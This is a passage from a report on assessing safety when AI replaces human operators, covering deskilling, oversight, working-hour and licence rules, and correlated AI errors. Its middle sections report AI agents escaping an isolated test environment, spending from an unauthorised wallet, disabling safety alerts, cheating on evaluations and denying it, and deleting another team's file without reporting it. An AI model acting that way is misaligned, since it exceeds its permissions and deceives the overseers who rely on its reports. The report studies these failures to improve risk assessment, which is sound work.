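In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors,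 it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this group's final share was not significantly different from its starting share.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once people stop using the AI. That would be little help to a depot, because its operators will be in the position of the Polish doctors, relying on the AI on ordinary days and having to manage without it on the day it fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, possibly because some disliked it and used it little. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

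A third study followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved with experience in that time. Because the results are mixed, an assessor should not assume that skill falls by a fifth, or that it doesn't fall at all. It would be better to switch the AI off occasionally, under safe conditions, and measure how well the staff do without it.

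### A human in the loop

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by keeping a "human in the loop", someone who checks the AI's output or can stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Keeping a person involved doesn't preserve the old assessment, because the person's job has changed. The depot's old assessment had an operator who filled tanks, but nobody who supervised the filling. Supervision is a new safety measure, and someone has to work out how often it will fail.

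In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as a layer of safety that people have to design, staff and test. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To monitor effectively, the overseer must get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and there must be an action that would help.

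Any one of these can be missing. A depot supervisor who sees only the AI's estimate of the tank level may be unable to tell when it is wrong. A supervisor who does notice may be unable to stop the flow, as at Buncefield, where the control room had no emergency stop for two pipelines. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. Some of the Dutch train drivers had a similar concern. They expected to be held responsible for the system's mistakes, so they wanted the display to show when it was about to brake.

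Oversight can also add errors of its own. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the AI mishandles one fill in 1,000 and a supervisor catches and corrects seven in ten of those errors. The supervisor also takes over needlessly in one good fill in 100 and, being out of practice, mishandles one in ten of these:

errors missed: 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 per fill

errors added: 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001 per fill

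The total is about 0.0013 errors per fill, compared with 0.001 for the AI alone, so the supervisor makes filling less safe despite catching most of the AI's mistakes. An assessor who counted only the mistakes caught would have recorded an improvement. The depot has to measure needless interventions as well as missed errors to find the supervisor's net effect.

Checking every output also becomes harder as the number of outputs grows. In February 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that people in the financial industry had told the Bank of England that this approach was failing in regulated firms. That May, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, also questioned it. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators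 question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

Accountability gives senior managers a reason to pay for testing and to limit what the AI may do. But it doesn't catch errors, so an assessor can't count it in the calculation as a check that does. The law firm Freshfields explains that the FSB distinguishes six forms of human oversight, such as approving every decision or stepping in only for exceptions, and expects firms to match the form to the risk and the AI's autonomy. Each form would need its own estimate of how often it fails.

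Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish real-time oversight from oversight of the system over days or weeks. At the depot, an engineer who reviews a month of fills might notice that the AI has begun to stop later and later, and have it retrained before a tank overflows. The assessor can reasonably credit this review with keeping the AI's error rate down, but not with stopping an overflow that has begun, because the engineer will not see the data until the end of the month.

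## Which safety measures rely on the operator being human?

Some of an organisation's safety measures act on the operator, such as limits on working hours, licence requirements and discipline for breaking the rules. Nearly all of these measures date from a time when every operator was a person, and they depend on the fact that people get tired, worry about losing their jobs and can only be in one place at a time. When AI takes over a task, some of the measures no longer serve a purpose, and others still matter but have to work differently. The danger arises when a measure stops working but the organisation still relies on it in its risk assessment.

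### Working hours, drink and drugs

In the United States, a truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours after ten hours off duty, because tired people drive badly. An AI doesn't get tired or intoxicated, so neither this limit nor alcohol and drug tests apply to it, and the assessment should count that in its favor. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for about three in ten US road deaths, but few of those drivers are driving heavy trucks, so the gain is larger for taxis and private cars than for freight.

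The limit on hours also caps how long each truck is on the road. Suppose that an AI has 30% fewer crashes per hour than a person but drives 20 hours a day instead of 11 (made-up figures):

0.7 × 20 / 11 ≈ 1.27

Each truck then has 27% more crashes a day. If the company carries the same freight with fewer trucks, total crashes still fall by 30%. If it uses the extra hours to carry more freight, total crashes may rise.

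Breaks also give drivers a chance to inspect the truck. US drivers have to check that their load is secure within the first 50 miles and again at regular intervals. A driverless truck can keep going where a driver would have stopped, so the company needs another way to find a loose strap. The people who remain, such as staff who assist driverless trucks remotely, still get tired and need limits on their hours.

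### What a licence leaves untested

A driving test usually lasts less than an hour and covers a small part of what a driver needs to know. This is enough because examiners can take a lot for granted about every candidate, such as that they understand a bump under the car needs looking into. People who have the tested skills also tend to have many others, so a pass is evidence of how they would handle situations that didn't come up in the test. An AI could pass the same test and still lack abilities that every human candidate has.

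The outcome of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 depended on one of those abilities. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over out of the traffic, as its designers had specified for that case. The pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

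Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. Pulling over after a minor collision is good advice for people because they normally look first, but the designers programmed the software to pull over without that check. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

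Licensing therefore has to change when the driver is an AI. Developers have to test abilities that an examiner takes for granted, and nobody has a complete list of them. They can start with accident reports and with what people normally do after something has gone wrong, which driving tests hardly cover. People don't always do these things. The driver who first hit the pedestrian, for example, fled.

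### The driver as a backup

Car manufacturers also count on the driver when they assess ordinary parts such as the steering. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, analysts rate each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid harm. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

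Together the ratings determine how strict the development requirements are, on a scale from A to D. The standard has a table for this, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

Take a fault that makes the steering pull gently to one side at motorway speed. It could kill someone (S3), cars are often at that speed (E4), and nearly every driver would correct it without much thought (C1):

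3 + 4 + 1 = 8, level B

If the car has no driver, nobody is holding the wheel, and the cautious rating is C3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D

The steering is unchanged, but the target for random hardware failures that could cause the hazard drops from one per 10 million hours to one per 100 million. The old C1 rating can't be kept because it relies on a driver who is no longer there.

The automated driving system may be able to correct the steering, perhaps faster than a person would. That correction is then a safety measure and needs its own evidence. The controllability rating still applies to a small extent without a human driver, because under the standard it includes what passengers and people outside the vehicle can do. For example, a pedestrian can step out of the way of a slow delivery robot.

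In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed dropping requirements for manual controls that driverless vehicles don't need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). This is reasonable, since a brake pedal only improves safety if someone is there to press it. Whoever removes the pedal should still check that no one else relies on it, such as a tow truck crew.

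### Duties that need a body

When a truck breaks down beside a US highway, the driver has to turn on the hazard lights at once. Within ten minutes, as Truck Driver News explains, the driver also has to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, in front of the truck and behind it. On a divided highway, one of them goes 200 feet back. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet per second, so compared with a marker on the truck itself, the triangle is

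200 / 95 ≈ 2.1 seconds

closer to the approaching driver. A driverless truck has nobody to carry it there.

Two companies developing driverless trucks, Waymo and Aurora, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) reports that the companies had studies supporting their claim that motorists were just as likely to slow down for the beacons, but that unions disputed the studies. Vincent White, FMCSA's head at the time, pointed out that the beacons were only at the front of the cab, so a driver coming from behind might see the back of the truck first. He called the evidence that the beacons were visible from behind "inconclusive", according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous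 trucks*.

Aurora replied in *Standing Up for Safety* that it could still comply with the existing rule when it launched its trucks, but it sued the agency anyway. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA granted Aurora a waiver, and the company said it would drop the lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption that would also cover other companies with driverless trucks if they notified FMCSA in writing. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that the agency granted a five-year exemption in October 2026.

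The dispute was about whether beacons offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning that they are at least as safe as the warning triangles they replace. Settling it requires knowing how well triangles work in practice, including when a driver puts them out late or not at all. Beacons can come on immediately, and nobody has to walk along the roadside at night to place them.

But in a public comment reported by CDLLife, the owner of a small truck fleet objected that triangles need no power and stay visible even if the truck's electrical system fails completely. Such a failure could plausibly be why the truck is stuck at the roadside, so one fault could both stop the truck and put out its beacon. An experiment on how motorists react to a working beacon would not reveal this problem.

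So the duty to warn other drivers remains, and something else has to carry it out. The same applies to duties that no rule mentions, such as noticing smoke from a tyre or telling the police what happened. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the US Department of Transportation is planning regulations for driverless trucks. Those regulations can reassign the written duties fairly easily, but somebody has to watch what drivers do before the unwritten ones can be reassigned.

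### Speed, and being in one place

Some limits come free with a human operator. A clerk can type only so fast, so mistakes build up slowly enough for a weekly check to deal with them. Suppose a clerk makes 40 payments a day and gets one in 200 wrong, while an AI makes 4,000 a day and gets one in 2,000 wrong. In a five-day week:

clerk: 5 × 40 / 200 = 1 wrong payment

AI: 5 × 4,000 / 2,000 = 10 wrong payments

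The AI is ten times as accurate, but by the weekly check there are ten times as many wrong payments to recover. The check still works if the company runs it twice a day, because each check would again find about one error. The company could also cap the number of payments per hour, which was unnecessary when a person's typing speed limited it.

A person can also be in only one place at a time, so people who want to break a rule together have to find each other and talk, which takes time and gives others a chance to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Splitting a sensitive job between several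 operators gives less protection if the operators are agents that can find a way to communicate, or copies of one model that make identical errors.

### Permission and what is off limits

A clerk whose password opens the whole customer database usually looks up only the customers they are dealing with. Companies rely on this restraint because giving each person exactly the access they need is tedious. They expect staff to know that some things are off limits even when the system allows access.

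OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show that agents can't always be trusted with the same latitude as human operators. In September the company published reports of six incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

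*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes one of the minor incidents, the one closest to everyday office work. OpenAI had asked an internal model to update a trading app, and testing the app required a small fee in test currency. When the model failed to get the currency for free, it spent some from a wallet it had no authority to use. The currency had little real-world value, but most human testers who came across somebody else's wallet would probably have asked before spending from it.

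Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports on its models. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 reports of such cases from users. The largest category, at 43%, is "overeagerness", and about 7% of the reports concern unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI sorted them. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the incidents and severe in 3.4%.

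These counts are enough to show that access rights need changing, although they don't give an error rate, which would also require the number of tasks that went well. An assessor should assume that an agent may use anything its account can reach, and the organisation should restrict the account accordingly. This is easier with a new agent account than with the account of an employee who has collected permissions over many years.

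### Discipline and liability

The threat of punishment works on people because they have something to lose, such as wages or a licence. An AI agent has neither. Its owner can still lose money or a permit, as Cruise did when California suspended its driverless permits after the crash, and this gives the owner a reason to test and supervise the agent. But the threat does not deter the agent itself when it could take a shortcut.

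An organisation could try putting the threat in the agent's instructions. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Each model attempted the exercises with no warning, with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and with a stronger text that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the stronger text. Even then, eight models passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

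That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but the strongest text combined a threat with a list of what was forbidden, so the experiment can't show that the threat made any difference. Perhaps the models only needed clearer rules. Either way, an assessor can no longer count deterrence as a safety measure for the agent itself, and can credit written warnings only as far as tests on the particular model support.

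### Owning up

Near-miss reports, shift logs and handovers depend on operators admitting what went wrong, which people don't always do. The supervisors at Buncefield left the sticking gauge out of the defects log, and Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal regulators a false report about its crash. But a manager who suspects a problem can ask the operator, and often gets a truthful answer.

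Asking an AI what it did may be less useful than asking a person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. That October, OpenAI described an agent that had switched off automatic alerts and a false denial by an agent, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*.

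Self-reporting therefore needs a replacement, or at least a second source. This is fairly easy with software, since a separate system can record every action an agent takes, in far more detail than any shift log. The record is only useful if the agent can't alter it and somebody reads it.

### No standard AI operator

HSE can suggest a typical failure rate for operators who answer alarms because trained people are similar enough for a general figure to be useful. A similar figure for "an AI operator" would not be useful because models differ too much.

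Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

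OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Faisal gives rates of between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, well below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. For this purpose, an organisation that switches to another version of a model is replacing its operator.

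The figures are rough. For Opus 5.5 the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the scenarios may offer more or less temptation than a particular company's work. The ranking of the models also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. So an assessor needs a separate figure for each way a model could cause harm, rather than one overall rating.

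### A human measure that helped AI teams

Some safety measures designed for people also work on AI. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to deal with a problem when others could. They call this diffusion of responsibility, and organisations often counter it by putting one person in charge of safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents have the same problem and whether the same remedy works.

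In one task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Both were impossible together. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average came to

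(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

and the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

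Transcripts showed that agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. Those that didn't fix it ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers estimated that these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across models.

Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. Other familiar measures did not reliably help, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety.

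Appointing a safety lead may also work with AI agents because it doesn't depend on fear of blame. It makes the whole system's safety one agent's task, and agents are good at sticking to their tasks. Peer review has just as long a record among people, but it mostly failed with agents here, so a measure's success with people is a weak guide to whether it will work with agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and their results varied by task. When agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points below the single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. An organisation that tests a safety lead on one job would have to test it again before relying on it for another.

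## What happens to the numbers when two checks are no longer independent?

The calculations for the fuel depot multiplied one probability by another, which is right only if the failures are independent. When AI takes over a job, the failures can stop being independent without anyone noticing, because one piece of software may now do what separate people or devices used to do.

### Multiplying the layers

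Layer of protection analysis is a common way of doing such sums. The analyst picks an initiating event, which is whatever starts the sequence that could end in an accident, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then lists the safety measures that could each stop the sequence alone, and multiplies:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability of failure on demand of each independent safety measure

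After the Buncefield explosion, a task group of companies and regulators proposed this method for deciding how reliable a tank's overfill protection must be (Chambers and Pearson, 2011, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*).

Here is a constructed example. The pressure in a gas tank rises too far once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and an operator who should respond fails to do so one time in ten. If the operator fails, a spring-loaded relief valve should open, and it sticks one time in a hundred:

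0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

or one in 10,000 years. The company now replaces the operator with an AI that fails to respond properly to only 2% of alarms. Like-for-like substitution gives

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002 accidents per year

or one in 50,000 years, five times better than before.

But the same AI also runs the tank from day to day. In 30% of the events, the pressure rises because the AI has crashed or lost its sensor data, so it can't respond to the alarm either. It fails in all of those events and in 2% of the rest:

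0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314

0.1 × 0.314 × 0.01 = 0.000314 accidents per year

That is one accident in about 3,200 years, about three times as many as before, even though the component the company installed is five times better than the operator.

A better AI would hardly help, because even if it never missed an alarm while it was running, its failure probability would still be 0.3. Reducing the overlap between the two jobs would help much more. If the AI were out of action in only about 8% of the events, it would be as likely to fail as the operator, because 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 is roughly 0.1.

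An AI good enough to run the tank might also prevent some of the events, but it can't prevent the ones that start with its own failure. Those make up 0.03 of the 0.1 events a year, so even if the AI prevented all the others, the tank would still have 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 accidents a year.

### One cause, several failures

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause defeats several safety measures at once, as the stuck gauge did at Buncefield.

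For hardware, analysts often use a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also takes out its twin. Two level switches that each fail once in a hundred demands would both fail once in 10,000 if they were independent. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (a made-up figure), the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about eleven times higher. The second switch is still worth having, but it is worth much less than the multiplication suggests.

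Colin Chambers of HSE's Science Division has tried adapting layer of protection analysis to AI. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, fills in a sample worksheet for a self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. In one scenario, its navigation gets worse as conditions change, which leads to a dangerous error once in ten years. Four safety measures could prevent a collision:

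| Safety measure | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Software that detects anomalies and stops the vehicle | 0.1 |
| Operator who can take over remotely | 0.1 |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser ranging | 0.01 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. Chambers also comments on each measure's independence. The anomaly detector, for example, may fail together with the main AI if developers trained both on similar data. Chambers concludes that independence "cannot be assumed", but the detector still gets full credit in the calculation.

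If the detector adds no protection, the result is one in 100,000 years, which meets the target. If the remote operator and the person at the button are also the same person, who fails at both tasks or neither, the result is one in 10,000 years, ten times the target. The worksheet is only an illustration, but it shows that a comment about dependence has no effect on the result unless the assessor also changes a number.

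### How dependent are two people?

Assessors have had a way to change the number since about 1980, when Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US nuclear regulator. Their method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for how likely a second check is to fail once the first has failed. N is the probability that the second check would fail on its own. In this table N is 0.01, and the first check also fails once in a hundred times:

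| Dependence | Formula | Second check fails after the first | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely. At the higher levels, the quality of the second checker hardly matters. If N were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the figure for high dependence would fall only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

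Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person checking their own tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers it, and repeating the addition the next day makes it practically independent of the first. But a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so dependence for that kind of error is high or complete. Running the same AI twice has a similar limitation, since the second run may correct a random slip but not a misunderstanding that recurs in every run.

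Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual", and they expect more dependence when the two have similar training and status. This presumably applies to two pilots in a cockpit or two doctors reading the same scan. An AI that shares failures with the other check should therefore be compared with a human operator who also shares some, rather than one who shares none.

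In the tank example, suppose that the old operator also ran the tank and that the operator's own mistakes caused the same 30% of events. With moderate dependence, an operator who has made such a mistake misses the alarm with a probability of (1 + 6 × 0.1)/7 ≈ 0.23. Over all the events,

moderate dependence: 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14

high dependence: 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24

The AI's 0.314 is now 2.3 or 1.3 times the operator's figure, down from three times. The AI still comes out worse because the example assumes that it is out of action, whereas an alarm can make a person realise their mistake. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that dependence in nuclear operators comes from a wrong idea of the situation that persists, and that new information from any source can break this dependence. A crashed AI can't correct itself, but one that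 has only misjudged the pressure might do so if it gets a reading from another sensor.

The THERP formulas are a convention with little evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann first tried values of about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the middle levels, but dropped them because they made low dependence look far too different from no dependence. They chose the present values because the results seemed realistic, and advised analysts to use real data instead when available.

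More than four decades later, analysts still use the formulas unchanged, according to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. They point out that all five are versions of one formula,

a + (1 − a) × N

where a is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The AI's 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 has the same form, with a = 0.3. Yang and Park also turn the formula round to estimate a from counts of failures. If the first action failed in w trials and both failed in m of them,

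a = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

They tested this on students running a simulated nuclear plant. Across their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from about 0.2 to 1, always above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the examples include no pairs without a double failure, so the estimates are probably too high.

Analysts also disagree about whether to assume dependence or independence by default. THERP treats dependence between small steps as normal, so anyone who claims independence has to justify it. For larger groups of tasks, Whaley and colleagues consider independence more likely and ask analysts to justify dependence instead. Assuming independence may be reasonable for different crews at different times, but it is risky for two functions that run on the same software.

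### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A company could try to avoid the problem by having a different AI model do the checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It compared each pair among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and among 349 models on 12,032 questions from another.

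On the first leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same underlying design. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore have fewer errors to catch but miss a larger share of them. (Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on an answer that was actually right.)

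Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. On the main set of 1,000 items the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

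9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. The panel was hardly more accurate than its best member. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, and the pair with the most similar errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

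Panels of people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of items. People were not fully independent either, but they were clearly less dependent on each other than the AI models. Kohli had to estimate these figures by drawing ten answers at random from the pool for each item, a method that can't detect dependence between people who share the same training or talk to each other. The difference in dependence between two colleagues and two AI models may therefore be smaller than in these figures.

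### Forty-eight programs for one missile defence

Programming has the longest record of such experiments. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students independently wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, which wrote in three programming languages. After an initial screening, 48 programs remained, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs.

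At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, so voting helped even though the programs were not independent. But one terrible program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group can usually outvote a program like that. Voting did little against the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about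 416 failures, close to the 419 of the worst group.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

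### An AI that checks another AI

Suppose that an AI gets one answer in ten wrong and that a second, equally accurate AI answers the same questions. A person looks at every case where they disagree, so an error gets through only if both give the same wrong answer. With three wrong answers to choose from and independent errors, the second AI would repeat a given error with a probability of

0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.03

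Now suppose that the second AI is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong (a made-up figure), and that it then picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the first leaderboard of Kim and colleagues:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The check catches 70% of the errors instead of 97%. That is still useful, and a company could reasonably pay for it, but it would be a mistake to put the share of missed errors at 0.03 in the risk assessment.

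The errors that remain are also hard to find, because the two models agree on them. In Kohli's study, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. A company that sends only disagreements to a person would never check these items.

AI checkers can also distort the figures used in an assessment. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. An organisation that estimates an AI's error rate this way will tend to underestimate it, and then multiply the result by a second figure that is too low for the same reason.

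### The same model at a hundred sites

Common-cause failure can also connect sites that have nothing to do with each other. Imagine 100 depots, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. Whether their failures are independent or not, the expected number is

100 × 0.01 = 1 failure per year

If the 100 depots fail independently, the chance that ten or more have a serious failure in one year is less than one in ten million. If they all run the same AI and every serious failure comes from a fault they share, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. No single depot's assessment would show the difference, because the figure for each site is still 1%. The difference matters to the fire service and to a country that gets its fuel from those depots.

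Using different models reduces this problem but may not remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, only

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model in the same way, they would choose the same quarter and 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of the applicants still got no interview.

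Sharing a model also has advantages. The developer can fix a fault found at one depot at all of them, which is much faster than retraining a hundred operators. Evidence also accumulates faster. The 3,000 error-free fills that would take one depot about 58 years would take 100 depots 30 weeks, provided that their tanks and fuels are similar enough for the results to carry over. Installing each new version at a few sites first limits the danger and keeps most of these benefits.

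### Getting independence back

For the gas tank, the simplest solution is a pressure switch with its own sensor and wiring that shuts the inlet without any AI. Even if it fails one time in ten, five times as often as the AI in its tests, it brings the accident frequency back to 0.0001 a year. The company can also keep the AI's response as an extra measure:

0.1 × 0.314 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00003 accidents per year

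or one in about 32,000 years. This works only if the switch really shares nothing with the AI, including its power supply and the valve that it closes.

If no simple switch can do the checking and AI has to, the designer can use a different method for each check. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose two channels for detecting obstacles ahead of a driverless freight train. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and the train treats the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, three such pairs could meet a target of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours at up to 120 km/h. They also propose two differently trained networks as an alternative, but the later findings on shared errors make that option look weaker.

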